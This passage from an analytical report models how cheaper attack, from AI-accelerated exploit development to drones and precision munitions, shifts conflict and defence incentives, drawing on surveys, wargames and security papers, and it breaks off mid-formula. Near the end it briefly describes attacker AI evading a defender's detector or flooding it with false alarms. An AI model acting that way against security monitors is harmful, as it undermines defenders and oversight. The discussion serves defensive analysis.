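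When k falls, a company loses that protection even if its defences don't change. Murphy and Stone expect many companies to improve their defences only after an attack has hurt them. In August 2025 they predicted a large increase in attacks on weak targets, which matches what the NCSC described 15 months later. The agency also saw no real attacks in which AI made a new class of attack possible, according to techUK's *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them* (2026). So far, the evidence supports the worry about cheap attacks on neglected systems better than the worry about new kinds of attack.

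### Expensive operations

Some scholars doubt that a game about cheap attack describes cyber conflict. Their standard example is Stuxnet, malware that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant and became public in 2010. Lindsay (2013), in *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare*, argued that strong states could mount an operation this complex but weak ones could not. Slayton (2017), in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, estimated that Stuxnet very likely cost the attackers much more than it cost the defenders. By the cost-ratio definition, the balance in that case would favour defence.

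Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine supported the same view. Cyber attacks played a fairly small part, although many experts had expected a decisive cyber offensive. Withers attributes this to the difficulty of timing a sophisticated attack to match a military campaign, since each one requires months of planning and thousands of hours of labour.

AI agents weaken this argument because they replace labour. Developing an exploit in half a day instead of three weeks removes part of the delay that Withers describes. But an operation like Stuxnet also needed detailed knowledge of one particular plant and a way to reach machines inside it, and faster exploit development provides neither. The NCSC and FBI accounts of autumn 2026 describe nothing like such an operation. The fall in costs is well documented for simple attacks, but it is still largely a forecast for complex ones.

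Slayton also found that both sides probably valued the outcome at far more than the cost of the operation. If so, a lower cost would have had little effect on the decision by Stuxnet's makers to go ahead. Cheaper operations matter most to attackers for whom k was previously too high, such as criminals and smaller states.

### Copying instead of taking

A second objection is that the prize can be copied. In the hawk-dove game, a dove loses whatever a hawk takes from it. But a spy who copies an aircraft's design leaves the original in place, so the attacker's gain and the victim's loss can be quite different amounts.

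To adapt the payoffs to this case, suppose each of two countries can break into the other's systems. When an intrusion succeeds, the attacker gains g and the victim loses ℓ. The matrix below is an illustration, not a published model, and again shows the payoff to the player named on the left.

| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | sg − (k + r) − sℓ | sg − (k + r) |
| Dove | −sℓ | 0 |

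Attacking is better than holding back if sg exceeds k + r, whatever the other side does. The cost of a fight, C, is not in this condition because two intruders never meet and fight. In the original game, that cost kept the hawk share between 0% and 100%. Without it, if all players are alike, either nobody attacks or everybody does.

Suppose s = 0.5, g = 4, ℓ = 6 and r = 1. If k is 1.5, an attack gains 2 on average and costs 2.5, so both countries hold back and get 0. If k falls to 0.5, an attack costs 1.5 and both countries attack. Each gains 0.5 from its own intrusions and loses 3 to the other's, for a payoff of −2.5. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The original game is also one when C is below V, but here the fall in k produces it. The objection is therefore right about the original matrix, but cheap attack is still a danger.

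Mutual attack isn't always harmful. If ℓ were only 0.5, each country would lose 0.25 to the other's spying and come out 0.25 ahead. Some espionage may be like this, for instance if it reassures each side about the other's plans.

Criminal attacks often fall into the harmful category. The attack on IDC Frontier halted a frozen-food distributor's shipments to 1,200 business partners, and the criminals could not have collected most of those partners' losses as ransom. Boston 25 News' *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks* puts Jaguar Land Rover's direct losses from a 2025 attack at more than $260 million, excluding its suppliers' losses. The victim's loss, ℓ, doesn't affect the attacker's decision, so an attack can be worth making for a small gain even if it causes enormous damage.

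Ransomware is also closer to the original hawk-dove game than spying is. The criminals block access to a system and offer to restore it for a payment, so the victim can concede, as in Baliga and Sjöström's bargaining model.

### Restraint between states

The last objection is that rival governments have done each other much less harm than we would expect if cyber attacks were so cheap and so hard to trace. *The Dynamics of Cyber Conflict between Rival Antagonists, 2001–11* (Valeriano and Maness, 2014) found that cyber incidents between rival states were less common than the talk of cyber war suggested, and mostly minor. Lohn likewise notes that many scholars consider the effects of cyber operations small and reversible, although this may understate the value of information that spies gather over years.

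Expected retaliation can explain much of this restraint. A government that steals documents can expect a protest or sanctions, while one that causes deaths might face a military response. If r rises steeply at some level of damage, an attacker often does best by staying just below that level. The head of the NCSC, quoted by Boston 25 News, said that Russia intentionally keeps its cyber campaigns below the threshold of armed conflict. If so, a fall in k should lead to more small attacks between states, but not necessarily to larger ones. Lohn mentions the related idea that cyber operations can act as a "pressure release valve" that lets rivals compete without using force.

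Criminals don't have the same reasons for restraint as rival governments, and they may account for most of the recent increase. Experts who spoke to The Straits Times believed that the attacks in Japan and South Korea were mainly for money, and one saw no evidence that any state was directly involved. The past behavior of rival governments is therefore a poor guide to how criminals will respond to cheaper attacks.

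AI agents could also weaken the restraint between governments. To stay below a threshold, an attacker must control how much damage an attack does, and Withers expects automated operations to give people fewer chances to step in and de-escalate. A victim that can't tell criminals from a rival's intelligence service may also retaliate against the wrong party. These are arguments about what might happen, and the incidents of 2026 aren't evidence for or against them.

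The earlier restraint may partly reflect failed attacks. Britain and members of the European Union attributed a December 2025 attack on Poland's power grid to Russia's security service, the FSB. According to Boston 25 News, the attack could have cut off electricity to 500,000 people if it had worked. It would count as minor in a tally based on damage, but a similar attempt with a higher chance of success, s, might do more damage.

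## Uncrewed and precise weapons

Soldiers and pilots risk their lives in an attack, as cyber attackers rarely do, and the prospect of losing them gives a government a reason to hold back. A drone removes that reason, because its owner loses only a machine when the enemy shoots it down. Drones and guided weapons can also cost less to buy and do less damage around a target. Each of these changes affects a different part of the game, although people call them all "cheaper war".

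Taking the crew out of a weapon lowers C, as in the earlier example of uncrewed vehicles. It also lowers the launch cost k, because even an unopposed mission can end in a crash that kills the pilot. Cheap munitions lower the monetary part of k. They also raise the success chance s if the attacker can afford to send more of them than the defender can stop. Precision raises the surviving share d for an attacker who wants to keep what it captures. If it also reduces civilian deaths, it may cause less outrage and so lower the expected retaliation r.

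In the earlier surviving-share example, a weapon that left 80% of the prize intact gave the attacker a gain of 2.4 at a launch cost of 3. Cutting that cost to 2 would make the attack profitable. Raising s alone wouldn't, since even an attack certain to succeed would only break even.

Older weapons often forced a choice between safety and precision. Walsh and Schulzke (2018), in *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, give the example of mortars, which usually hit a chosen target more selectively than artillery but put their crews closer to the enemy. Bomber crews had to choose between flying low to aim well and flying high to stay safe. An armed drone can circle over a suspected target for hours while its operator sits thousands of miles away. Walsh and Schulzke infer that drones narrow the bargaining range, as lower costs of war do in Fearon's model.

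### Readiness to launch an attack

In *Remote Controlled Restraint*, Lin-Greenberg (2019) tested whether drones make people more willing to use force. In one experiment, 78 military officers at two US Air Force colleges read that a hostile state was developing chemical weapons and that the United States planned to destroy the factory. The plan used special operations troops, a crewed bomber or a drone, depending on the version. Every version gave the enemy a 50% chance of attacking the American force and described success as moderately likely.

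Of the officers asked about a mission with ground troops, 8% would have recommended it, compared with 31% for a bomber and 63% for a drone. Each group had only 25 to 27 officers, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but chance is unlikely to explain the gap between 8% and 63%. A third of the drone group mentioned the low risk to American forces when explaining their answer, and nobody in the other groups did. Still, 37% rejected the drone mission. Some doubted that a drone could destroy the factory, and others feared that a failed attack would provoke the enemy into using the weapons.

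When Lin-Greenberg put the same question to 303 members of the American public, the weapon made no significant difference. Support was 61% for ground troops, 52% for a bomber and 57% for a drone. He then asked a second sample of 1,609 people whether they approved of the government's plan, and varied the mission's chance of success. This question is closer to the choice that citizens face. The table shows the share who approved.

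| | Low chance of success | High chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Ground troops | 16% | 53% |
| Crewed aircraft | 20% | 61% |
| Drone | 40% | 77% |

Drones raised approval whether the mission was likely to succeed or fail, but the chance of success mattered more. A drone mission that would probably fail was less popular than a ground mission that would probably work. If leaders weigh safety and success in the same way, they will be less tempted to use a weapon that spares their own troops but often misses than its safety alone suggests.

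Walsh and Schulzke (2015) found a smaller effect in an earlier and larger study, *The Ethics of Drone Strikes*. They recruited over 3,000 Americans online and gave each person one of twelve mock news stories about a planned American attack in Yemen. The stories combined three kinds of force (drones, piloted aircraft and ground troops) with four purposes: fighting terrorists, stopping mass killing, punishing a state that threatened oil shipments, and protecting a government from its internal opponents.

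As the stories intended, participants expected the fewest American casualties from drones and the most from ground troops. Support for force was higher with drones than with ground troops for all four purposes, and higher than with piloted aircraft for every purpose except stopping mass killing. But average support stayed between "somewhat approve" and "somewhat disapprove", and replacing ground troops with drones raised it by about as much as the difference in support between men and women. Walsh and Schulzke concluded that drones could tip opinion when the public was closely divided but would seldom make an unpopular war popular.

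Even that modest effect may be an overestimate. People who learn that a government has chosen drones may guess why, for instance that the area is too dangerous for troops, so the comparison may reflect their guesses about the mission as well as the weapon. McDonald and Walsh (2020), in *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*, ran three new versions of the experiment in which participants believed the weather had determined the choice between drones and ground troops. Support for the attack was then the same for both.

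Lin-Greenberg's second public experiment stated the chance of success, which left participants less to guess, and still found a gap of 24 percentage points between drones and ground troops. But participants could have inferred other things from the weapon, such as the operation's size or length, so the effect on the public is uncertain. The evidence is stronger for officers, who plan missions and would have to explain a failure, although it comes from a much smaller sample.

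Lin-Greenberg also asked seven teams of national security professionals to plan a reconnaissance flight along a hostile border, using a drone or a crewed aircraft with similar sensors. Six teams chose the drone alone, and the seventh sent both because it thought the enemy was less likely to shoot at a crewed plane. Every team had to send something, so the exercise shows that most teams preferred the drone, but not that drones lead to flights that wouldn't otherwise take place.

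American drone strikes in Pakistan, where the United States wasn't officially at war, are consistent with a lower threshold for using force. According to Walsh and Schulzke (2018), there were never more than four in a year before 2008, about 36 in 2008 and about 122 in 2010. But the United States also loosened its rules in 2008, so operators no longer had to identify a named militant leader before firing. Strikes had already fallen to 73 in 2011, and they fell to 48 after the government began tightening the rules in early 2012. The aircraft were still available, so the cost of using them can't have been the only influence on the number of strikes.

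### Responses to a lost drone

A state may also react less strongly to losing a drone than to losing a crewed aircraft. In October 2015, Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace. Russia publicly denied losing any aircraft and took no visible action. A month later, Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and a Russian pilot died. Russia then bombed Turkish-backed rebels and a Turkish supply convoy in Syria, sent warships with long-range air defences to the Mediterranean and imposed sanctions.

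The two incidents differed in more than the presence of a pilot, since the jet was also the second aircraft Russia had lost to Turkey in two months. To hold the other circumstances constant, Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, ran seven wargames with 28 people who had military experience. Each team of three to five acted as American military planners and had 30 minutes to respond to a crisis between two fictional states. One of them, Katunia, had shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over the territory of its rival, an American ally. Four teams read that the aircraft was a Predator drone, while the other three read that it was a crewed plane and that all four people on board had died.

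All three teams that lost a crew recommended a military strike, and none of the four that lost a drone did. If three of the seven teams would have recommended a strike regardless of whether the aircraft had a crew, random assignment would have put all three in the crewed group only one time in 35, so chance is an unlikely explanation even with so few teams.

The teams that lost a drone still wanted to discourage further attacks, so they proposed diplomatic protests, threats of sanctions, fighter escorts for later flights and a show of force near the border. Three of the four worried that a weak response would harm America's reputation, but they considered a strike too likely to start a war. "We are not going to war over a Predator," one officer said. In the other group, two teams planned to send forces into Katunia to recover the bodies, knowing this could widen the conflict.

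In the crewed version, unlike the drone version, the aircraft carried people and they died. Lin-Greenberg's 2019 survey of 78 officers separated these two differences by varying what happened to the pilot of a downed spy plane. The table shows how many officers chose a military response, either a show of force or a limited air strike on the missile site.

| Aircraft lost | Any military response | Air strike |
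|---|---|---|
| Drone | 37% | 21% |
| Crewed, pilot rescued | 53% | 32% |
| Crewed, pilot captured | 68% | 26% |
| Crewed, pilot killed | 81% | 57% |

The pilot's death had a large effect on support for an air strike. Support was also higher when the pilot survived than when the aircraft was a drone, but with about 20 officers in each group, those smaller differences could be chance. A later survey of 158 officers, described in the 2022 article, again found harsher responses to the loss of a crewed plane, even when the pilot survived. Officers may reason that an enemy who fires at a crewed aircraft is willing to kill, and that the pilot survived by luck.

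The response to losing an aircraft seems to depend much less on its price than on whether it had a crew. Iran shot down an American naval drone worth $130 million in 2019. President Trump stressed that nobody had been on board, and the United States answered with a cyber attack instead of bombing. The crewed plane in the wargames cost only $17 million, yet losing it led every team to propose a strike. Losing an expensive drone can therefore have little political effect, and estimates of C based only on the price of equipment will be misleading.

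The drawback of restraint by a drone's owner is that it lowers the expected retaliation, r, for shooting the drone down. In June 2017, Pakistan destroyed an Iranian drone that had flown deep into its airspace, although it had not shot down the crewed Iranian aircraft that had crossed the border in earlier years. Iran did not comment publicly. In another wargame, Lin-Greenberg found that players were also more willing to shoot down an opponent's drones than its crewed aircraft.

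Drones may therefore lead to more missions and more shootdowns, but fewer reprisals for each aircraft lost. The 2019 survey allows a rough estimate of the combined effect. With a crewed bomber, 31% of officers would have launched the mission and 57% would have wanted an air strike after a pilot's death, which multiply to 18%. With a drone, the figures are 63% and 21%, which multiply to 13%. On these figures, drones would lead to fewer retaliatory strikes overall, even though officers launched them twice as often. But if opponents shot down a third more of the drones they encountered than of the bombers, the advantage would disappear. The two questions concerned different missions, so the calculation can't predict a real rate of escalation, but it does show that the overall effect could easily go either way.

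In his later work, Lin-Greenberg is more confident that drones limit escalation. The publisher's summary of *The Remote Revolution* (Lin-Greenberg, 2025) gives three reasons: drones provide intelligence that can avert a dangerous clash, drone attacks offend the target's honour less, and governments respond less forcefully when they lose a drone. MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* reports his argument that drones have made military action more common but generally haven't led to wider war. He gives the example of Gary Powers, an American pilot whom the Soviet Union shot down and captured in 1960. The incident led to the cancellation of a summit between Eisenhower and Khrushchev. Lin-Greenberg thinks the summit would probably have continued if the aircraft had been a drone.

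Lin-Greenberg also warns of moral hazard, meaning that leaders take more risks because they expect to lose less. In *The Remote Revolution*, an account of a talk Lin-Greenberg gave in February 2026, Vercesi (2026) describes the likely result as more frequent but less intense confrontations. Lin-Greenberg calls his predictions probabilistic and makes them mainly for crises short of war. He expects restraint to weaken if repeated losses make it hard for a state to operate, which would happen sooner to a state with few drones.

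The experiments on lost aircraft are also limited because they cover only how owners react to losing an unarmed machine. When an armed drone kills people, the side deciding whether to retaliate has lost lives, just as it would have in an attack by a crewed plane. It may feel less insulted because the attacker was not there in person, but the wargames didn't test that.

### Fights that settle less

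A battle between machines may not do much to end a dispute if losing them hurts so little. Gartzke (2019) argues in *Blood and robots* that fighting that hurts each side less will become more frequent but less decisive. Like Fearon, he starts from each side's uncertainty about the other's strength and willingness to suffer. Fighting can reveal both and so bring the two sides closer to an agreement.

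A battle between machines still shows whose machines are better. But unless the machines are very expensive compared with what is at stake, it reveals little about how much either side would sacrifice to win. A government that sends drones might care deeply about the dispute, or might have joined only because it had little to lose. Its opponent can't tell which, and may keep fighting to find out. The war of attrition gives a similar result for a different reason, since contestants with lower daily losses hold out for longer.

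Gartzke then asks what happens when one side's robots have destroyed the other's. In his terms, the winner can conquer by taking what it wants or coerce by hurting the loser until it agrees. Coercion needs the loser's consent, and the loser can refuse and build more robots. If the winner wants more than a small concession, it may have to destroy factories or harm people. In the 1991 Gulf War, the bombing of Iraq destroyed much property but didn't persuade Saddam Hussein to leave Kuwait.

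The pressure to attack people is greater if only one side has robots. The weaker side finds no enemy soldiers on the battlefield, and destroying a few machines won't change a rich government's mind. The weaker side must then give in or look for people to hurt elsewhere, such as leaders, supply workers, allies or ordinary citizens. Gartzke therefore expects drones to shift violence towards civilians, even if the side using them is trying to reduce harm. So a technology that lowers C in battle could raise the total loss.

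The weakest step in Gartzke's argument is the claim that killing civilians would make the stronger side give up. His example is the American withdrawal from Somalia after 18 Americans died in Mogadishu, but those were soldiers, and the United States had little at stake there. In Lin-Greenberg's wargames, American deaths made planners more willing to use force. A weaker side that attacked civilians to end a war might therefore provoke a harsher war. It might still attack them if it had no better option, so Gartzke could be right about which targets it would choose even if the attacks failed to make the stronger side give up.

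Gartzke writes elsewhere in the article that automation may mainly move conflict from one place to another, which complicates the prediction about frequency. Where everyone expects the robot army to win, the weaker side will make concessions without a fight, as B did when only A's losses fell. The stronger side may also start to use force over issues that once seemed too minor. Fewer fights in the first group of disputes could offset more in the second, so a count of wars would be a poor test of the prediction. No war had yet been fought without human combatants, and Gartzke relied on theory and on comparisons with earlier wars.

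### Cheap weapons and costly defences

The average cost of a mission with a reusable weapon is the running cost plus the weapon's price multiplied by the chance of losing it. The Firebee, an American reconnaissance drone, flew 3,435 missions over Southeast Asia between 1964 and 1974. According to Walsh and Schulzke (2018), about 84% of the aircraft survived. If that is the rate per mission, losses added about 16% of a drone's price to the cost of each flight on average. A drone that explodes on its target is lost on every mission, so it has to be much cheaper to build before it lowers k.

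Early military drones reduced launch costs by less than they reduced the price of the aircraft. Lin-Greenberg puts the price of a Predator at just over $4 million, about a quarter of the price of the crewed plane in his wargames. But he cites Gilli and Gilli (2016), who point out that drones also need support staff and infrastructure. Those costs remain even when a drone returns safely, and they don't fall when the aircraft gets cheaper.

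Cheap munitions raise the chance of success, s, when more arrive than the defender can engage at once. Suppose, for illustration, that a one-way attack drone costs $50,000, and that the defender can engage 20 at once and stops 90% of those it engages. If ten drones come, one gets through on average, so each hit costs the attacker $500,000. If 40 come, an average of two of the engaged drones and all 20 of the others get through. The attacker spends four times as much but gets 22 times as many hits, at about $91,000 each. If the defender doubles its capacity to 40, the average falls to four hits, and each costs $500,000 again.

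Whether the defender can afford that extra capacity depends largely on the exchange ratio, which is what it spends to stop a weapon divided by what the attacker spends to send it. If the defender fires one $1 million missile at each $50,000 drone, the ratio is 20 to 1 in the attacker's favour. Firing may still be right, because a missile with a 90% chance of saving a $5 million transformer prevents an average loss of $4.5 million. But in a long campaign, the defender will probably run out of missiles or money first. If equally effective interceptors cost $25,000 each, the defender spends half as much as the attacker, and attacks in large numbers no longer exhaust it.

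A favourable exchange ratio for one kind of drone doesn't show that drones in general favour attack. The American campaigns against militants don't meet Fearon's test, which requires both sides to have the weapon, and the militants mostly couldn't shoot back. Walsh and Schulzke (2018) note that drones of that generation flew slowly, had few defences and did badly against enemy aircraft. A state with modern air defences could have destroyed many of them, which would have lowered s and raised the cost per mission.

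Drones can also help the defender directly. A cheap munition that destroys a truck or tank can stop an invading column as well as support one. Lin-Greenberg describes a proposal by Mahnken, Sharp and Kim (2020) to use drones to watch for signs that a rival is preparing to attack. Seeing an attack coming reduces the first-mover advantage, which in turn reduces the fear that drives both sides to strike early. He contrasts this with Lyall's (2020) argument that cheap drones supporting conventional forces make it easier to restart frozen conflicts. Both could be right, because the proposal uses drones to detect an attack, while Lyall is describing drones used to carry one out.

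If cheap drones help both sides equally, the θ in the first section's contest formula doesn't change. The same chance of winning then costs each side less, so an increase in attacks wouldn't by itself show that attack had gained an advantage over defence.

### Precision and civilian deaths

The United States armed the Predator partly to make strikes more precise. According to Walsh and Schulzke (2018), an unarmed Predator over Afghanistan found a man who matched Osama bin Laden's description in 2000. The plan was to hit him with a cruise missile, but it would have had to travel hundreds of miles. He could have left before it arrived, or other people could have walked into the area. Putting missiles on the drone itself removed most of that delay, which raised the chance of success and reduced the danger to bystanders.

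An accurate missile still kills the wrong person if its operator has chosen the wrong target. Drones made it easier to hit a vehicle but couldn't show who was inside. The first American drone strike in Pakistan, in June 2004, killed the Taliban leader Nek Mohammed, but also two young boys and several other people who may have been civilians. From 2008, operators could attack groups of armed men because their behaviour resembled that of militants, even when nobody knew who they were.

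The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, which counts the victims of these strikes, estimates that civilians made up between 11% and 39% of the dead in Pakistan and between 9% and 21% in Yemen. The ranges are wide partly because it is hard to establish who the victims were. One American official complained that colleagues counted the bodies and assumed they were all militants. The estimates show that civilians can make up a large share of the dead even when weapons are precise, and that the outcome depends on intelligence and rules of engagement as well as accuracy. They don't show that a crewed plane or ground troops would have killed fewer civilians.

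Civilian deaths can raise expected retaliation, r, through their effect on people who live near the target. Walsh and Schulzke cite research finding that accidental killings by American forces in Iraq led to more militant violence in the areas where the government had least support. In Afghanistan, support for the international coalition fell in villages where its forces had harmed civilians. If precise weapons prevent such deaths, they should reduce this kind of retaliation.

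But the attacker's own public may judge attacks with precise weapons more strictly. *Precision Weapons, Civilian Casualties, and Support for the Use of Force* (Walsh 2015), as summarised by beSpacific, reports two survey experiments. In one, the possibility of civilian deaths reduced support for an attack more than the possibility of military deaths or failure did. In the other, people who had read about precision weapons tolerated civilian harm less than people who had read about other weapons. Walsh's explanation is that people expect more of precise weapons, so they pay more attention to civilian deaths when they happen.

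An attacker with more precise weapons could therefore face as much criticism at home as before, for example if precision halved the number of civilian deaths but doubled the public's reaction to each one. The experiments don't measure whether the reaction is that strong, and they concern American opinion, which may have little influence on governments elsewhere.

Beliefs about intent may also matter. In Roblin's six survey experiments, described by Inkstick, support for force fell as civilian deaths went from accidental to foreseeable to intentional. Reading that a strike had been militarily effective softened people's reaction to civilian deaths but did not remove their concern. The more accurate people believe a weapon to be, the harder it may be for a government to persuade them that civilian deaths were accidental.

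## Defences that make attack fail or not pay

When attack gets cheaper, a defender can respond by making it more likely to fail or by leaving the attacker less to gain. Strategists call this denial, as opposed to punishment, which harms the attacker afterwards. Denial can change three quantities in the extended hawk-dove game. Hardening, such as a stronger door or a corrected program, lowers the success chance, s. Friction, such as a limit on how many passwords a visitor can try per hour, raises the launch cost, k. Backups and dispersal reduce what a successful attacker can gain.

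### Hardening, friction and smaller prizes

The table uses the earlier example in which both kinds of cost had fallen, with V = 10 and r = 0. The hawk share is again (sV − 2(k + r))/C, and the payoffs exclude the cost of the defence.

| Success chance s | Launch cost k | Fight loss C | Hawk share | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 5 | 100% | 2.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 5 | 40% | 4.4 |
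| 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 5.0 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 20 | 35% | 3.6 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 5 | 0% | 5.0 |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 5 | 0% | 5.0 |

Everyone attacks when s is 0.8. Hardening that cuts s to 0.3 leaves 40% attacking, and cutting it to 0.1 restores full sharing. If s stays at 0.8, even a fourfold rise in the damage from a fight leaves 35% attacking. Friction alone would have to raise the launch cost, k, from 0.5 to 4 to restore full sharing, but if hardening has already cut s to 0.3, a launch cost of 1.5 is enough.

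Dispersal reduces the gain from each attempt. In the earlier example of two countries that could copy each other's secrets, an attack was worthwhile if the success chance times the gain exceeded k + r. With s = 0.5, a gain of 4, k = 0.5 and r = 0, an attack brings in 2 on average, which exceeds k + r = 0.5. If the owner splits the secrets evenly among four stores and each needs a separate attempt, an attempt brings in only 0.5 on average, and attacking is no longer worthwhile. But if one stolen password opens all four stores, splitting the secrets achieves nothing. Backups are also a limited defence, because they reduce what a victim would pay to recover locked files but not what it might pay to stop a thief from publishing them.

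### How often a defence must succeed

Bashir, Shamszaman and colleagues (2026), in *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics*, give a simple condition for when an attack on a defended target stops paying. The attacker pays a cost for every attempt and gets the benefit only if the defence fails, so attacking is unprofitable if

probability that the defence succeeds > 1 − (attack cost / attack benefit).

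If an attempt costs 0.2 of what success would bring, the defence must stop more than 80% of attempts to make attacking unprofitable. If the ratio falls to 0.02, the defence must stop more than 98%, so it can let through only a tenth as many attempts. A defence that stops 90% of attempts is more than good enough in the first case, but in the second it leaves the attacker with an average return of five times the cost.

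The condition applies only to defended targets. Suppose attackers can't tell which targets have a defence, and the defence stops 99% of attempts. At a cost ratio of 0.2, attacking at random remains worthwhile until about 81% of targets have the defence. At 0.02, it remains worthwhile until about 99% do. If attackers can tell which targets are undefended, they choose those, however few there are.

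Bashir and colleagues also simulated how attack and defence spread when agents copy others who do better. Each agent could attack, defend itself, do both or do neither. In one version, any of 100 agents could meet any other, while in the second, 10,000 agents on a square grid met only their four nearest neighbours. In the first version, attackers and defenders coexisted under a wide range of conditions, and attacks declined gradually as the cost of attacking rose or defences improved. On the grid, the decline was abrupt, and agents that defended themselves without attacking took over in many more cases. Bashir and colleagues attribute this to clusters of defenders, which attackers could invade only at the edges. The grid didn't change the threshold for a profitable attack.

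This comparison rests on simulation alone, and the two versions differed in more than who met whom. The grid had a hundred times as many agents, and they added up their payoffs from four neighbours, whereas agents in the mixed population averaged theirs. Both differences reduce the influence of chance, which could by itself make the change sharper. Even when nobody attacks, the model gives defended agents a net benefit and undefended agents nothing, so defence spreads partly because of that assumption. An attacker on the internet can usually reach far more than four neighbours, so the grid represents attacks that spread between business partners better than it represents automated scanning.

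### The cheapest mix of discovery and repair

A defender can also discourage attackers from looking for flaws. Majumdar and Chavan (2026) study this for AI systems in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, although the mathematics would fit other software too. In a Stackelberg game, one side commits first and the other responds. Here the defender chooses how fast it will find flaws and how fast it will repair a system after a break-in. The attacker sees both rates and decides how much effort to put into searching.

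The two sides race to find a flaw. If the defender finds it first, the opportunity disappears. If the attacker does, it profits for as long as the repair takes. A small amount of search effort wins the race with a probability inversely proportional to the defender's discovery rate, and the average value of winning is inversely proportional to the repair rate. The attacker therefore makes no effort at all if

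discovery rate × repair rate ≥ (value of access × search productivity) / search cost.

The value of access is the attacker's profit per unit of time, and search productivity is how fast one unit of effort finds flaws. If access is worth 4, productivity is 1 and effort costs 1 per unit, the discovery rate multiplied by the repair rate must reach 4 for attack not to pay. A discovery rate of 4 and a repair rate of 1 would be enough, as would a rate of 2 for each.

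A defender who needs to improve both the discovery rate and the repair rate can deter attack most cheaply by choosing rates so that each one multiplied by its price per unit gives the same amount. For example, if a unit of discovery costs 0.6, a unit of repair costs 1.2 and both rates start at 1, the cheapest deterrent is a discovery rate of 2.83 and a repair rate of 1.41, at an extra cost of about 1.6.

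If the attacker's search cost falls to a tenth, the product of the defender's two rates must rise tenfold to deter attack. A defender who improved only discovery would need to find flaws ten times as fast, but one who improved both rates would need to raise each only about 3.2 times.

Deterrence may still not be worth buying. The next table uses the same prices and assumes that the defender loses 8 for each unit of time that the attacker has access. Each row shows the defender's best choice.

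| Attacker's search cost | Discovery rate | Repair rate | Chance of a break-in | Average time with access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.83 | 1.41 | 0% | 0 |
| 0.6 | 3.65 | 1.83 | 0% | 0 |
| 0.25 | 1.21 | 2.30 | 58% | 0.25 |
| 0.125 | 1.00 | 2.40 | 73% | 0.30 |

When attack becomes so cheap that the search cost falls below 0.6, the defender does better to give up on deterrence, accept some break-ins and concentrate on ending them quickly. At a search cost of 0.25, deterrence would cost 5.0, while the best choice costs about 3.7, including the losses from break-ins.

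That choice is based only on the defender's own losses. Larger losses justify deterrence in more cases, so a company that ignores the harm to its suppliers and customers will give up on deterrence too early. The disruption that spread from single companies in Japan and Britain suggests that this harm to others can be large.

Majumdar and Chavan prove the threshold and the rule for the cheapest mix, but they chose their numbers for illustration, not from data on attacks. They also simulated the random waiting times and got results close to their formulas, which confirms the algebra but doesn't test the assumptions, because the simulation makes the same ones. The model has one attacker and one flaw, and it assumes the attacker knows the defender's rates exactly, whereas real attackers often learn how fast a victim responds only by attacking it.

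A separate part of the article deals with how long it takes to remove every flaw from a fixed list. If each round of testing picks one of 1,000 known types of attack at random, and the defender repairs whatever it finds, covering the whole list takes about 7,500 rounds on average, most of them spent waiting for the last few. If the attacks fall into ten equal families and one repair removes a whole family, the average drops to about 29 rounds. But if new kinds of attack keep appearing, some may be unrepaired at any given moment even though the defender eventually repairs each one.

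### Patching and proof

In April 2026, Project Glasswing gave defenders a chance to raise their discovery rate before attackers had a tool like Claude Mythos Preview. The head start was short because Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public on 9 June, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model, according to its announcement *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*.

Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone writes a fix and users install it, a delay attackers don't face. Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, points out that defenders have to turn each discovery into a safe change. The change mustn't stop a working system or conflict with other software, and the defender may have to repeat it across many systems.

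Installing updates quickly matters more than it used to, because a published fix can reveal the flaw it repairs and attackers can now exploit that flaw sooner. On the earlier figures, skilled people needed about three weeks to build an exploit, so a company that installed updates within two weeks was on average a week ahead of an attacker who started work when the fix appeared. An attacker who now needs half a day is almost two weeks ahead of the same company. Most British businesses had no policy of updating even within two weeks, and finding flaws faster could leave many of them worse off for a time, because each new fix can reveal another flaw to attackers before these businesses install it.

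Formal verification avoids part of this race. Its users write down exactly what a program must or must not do, then prove mathematically that the program complies for every input the proof covers. Another program checks the proof. This has taken a lot of labour. The proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expected AI to make verification cheap enough to use on much more software. Language models often make things up, but this does little damage here because the proof checker rejects false proofs and the model has to try again. Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* makes a similar case for proving that flaws are absent instead of racing to repair them. Galois works in formal verification, so it has an interest in that conclusion.

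Ten months after Kleppmann's prediction, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude wrote the proofs, in some cases after fixing bugs it had found. One result shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

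A proof like this resembles a repair that removes a whole family of attacks. Its protection doesn't weaken as attempts get cheaper, because extra attempts can't exploit an error that the proof rules out. By contrast, a defence that stops 98% of independent attempts lets through one in 50 on average, so an attacker who can make thousands will almost certainly succeed.

Verification guarantees only the property that was proved. The RISC-V result doesn't cover larger inputs, other kinds of error or the rest of the software on the same machine. A proof about a program also doesn't stop an intruder who logs in with a default password. For now, verification is more likely to protect widely used code than the neglected systems that attackers exploited in autumn 2026.

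Software has a finite number of flaws, so if AI searches are thorough enough, the defender may eventually find nearly every flaw that an attacker could. That depends on flaws in old code being fixed faster than people and machines introduce new ones. Garfinkel and Dafoe made a related argument in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) that growing investment by both sides can favour attackers at first and defenders later.

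### When attackers adapt to the defence

The models so far treat the quality of a defence as something the defender controls. In Bono's model, the attacker's AI works against it in two ways. It strengthens attacks on any target, and it also makes the defender's AI less effective, for instance by learning to evade a detector or by flooding it with false alarms. The odds of a breach are

odds without AI × H/(1 + D),

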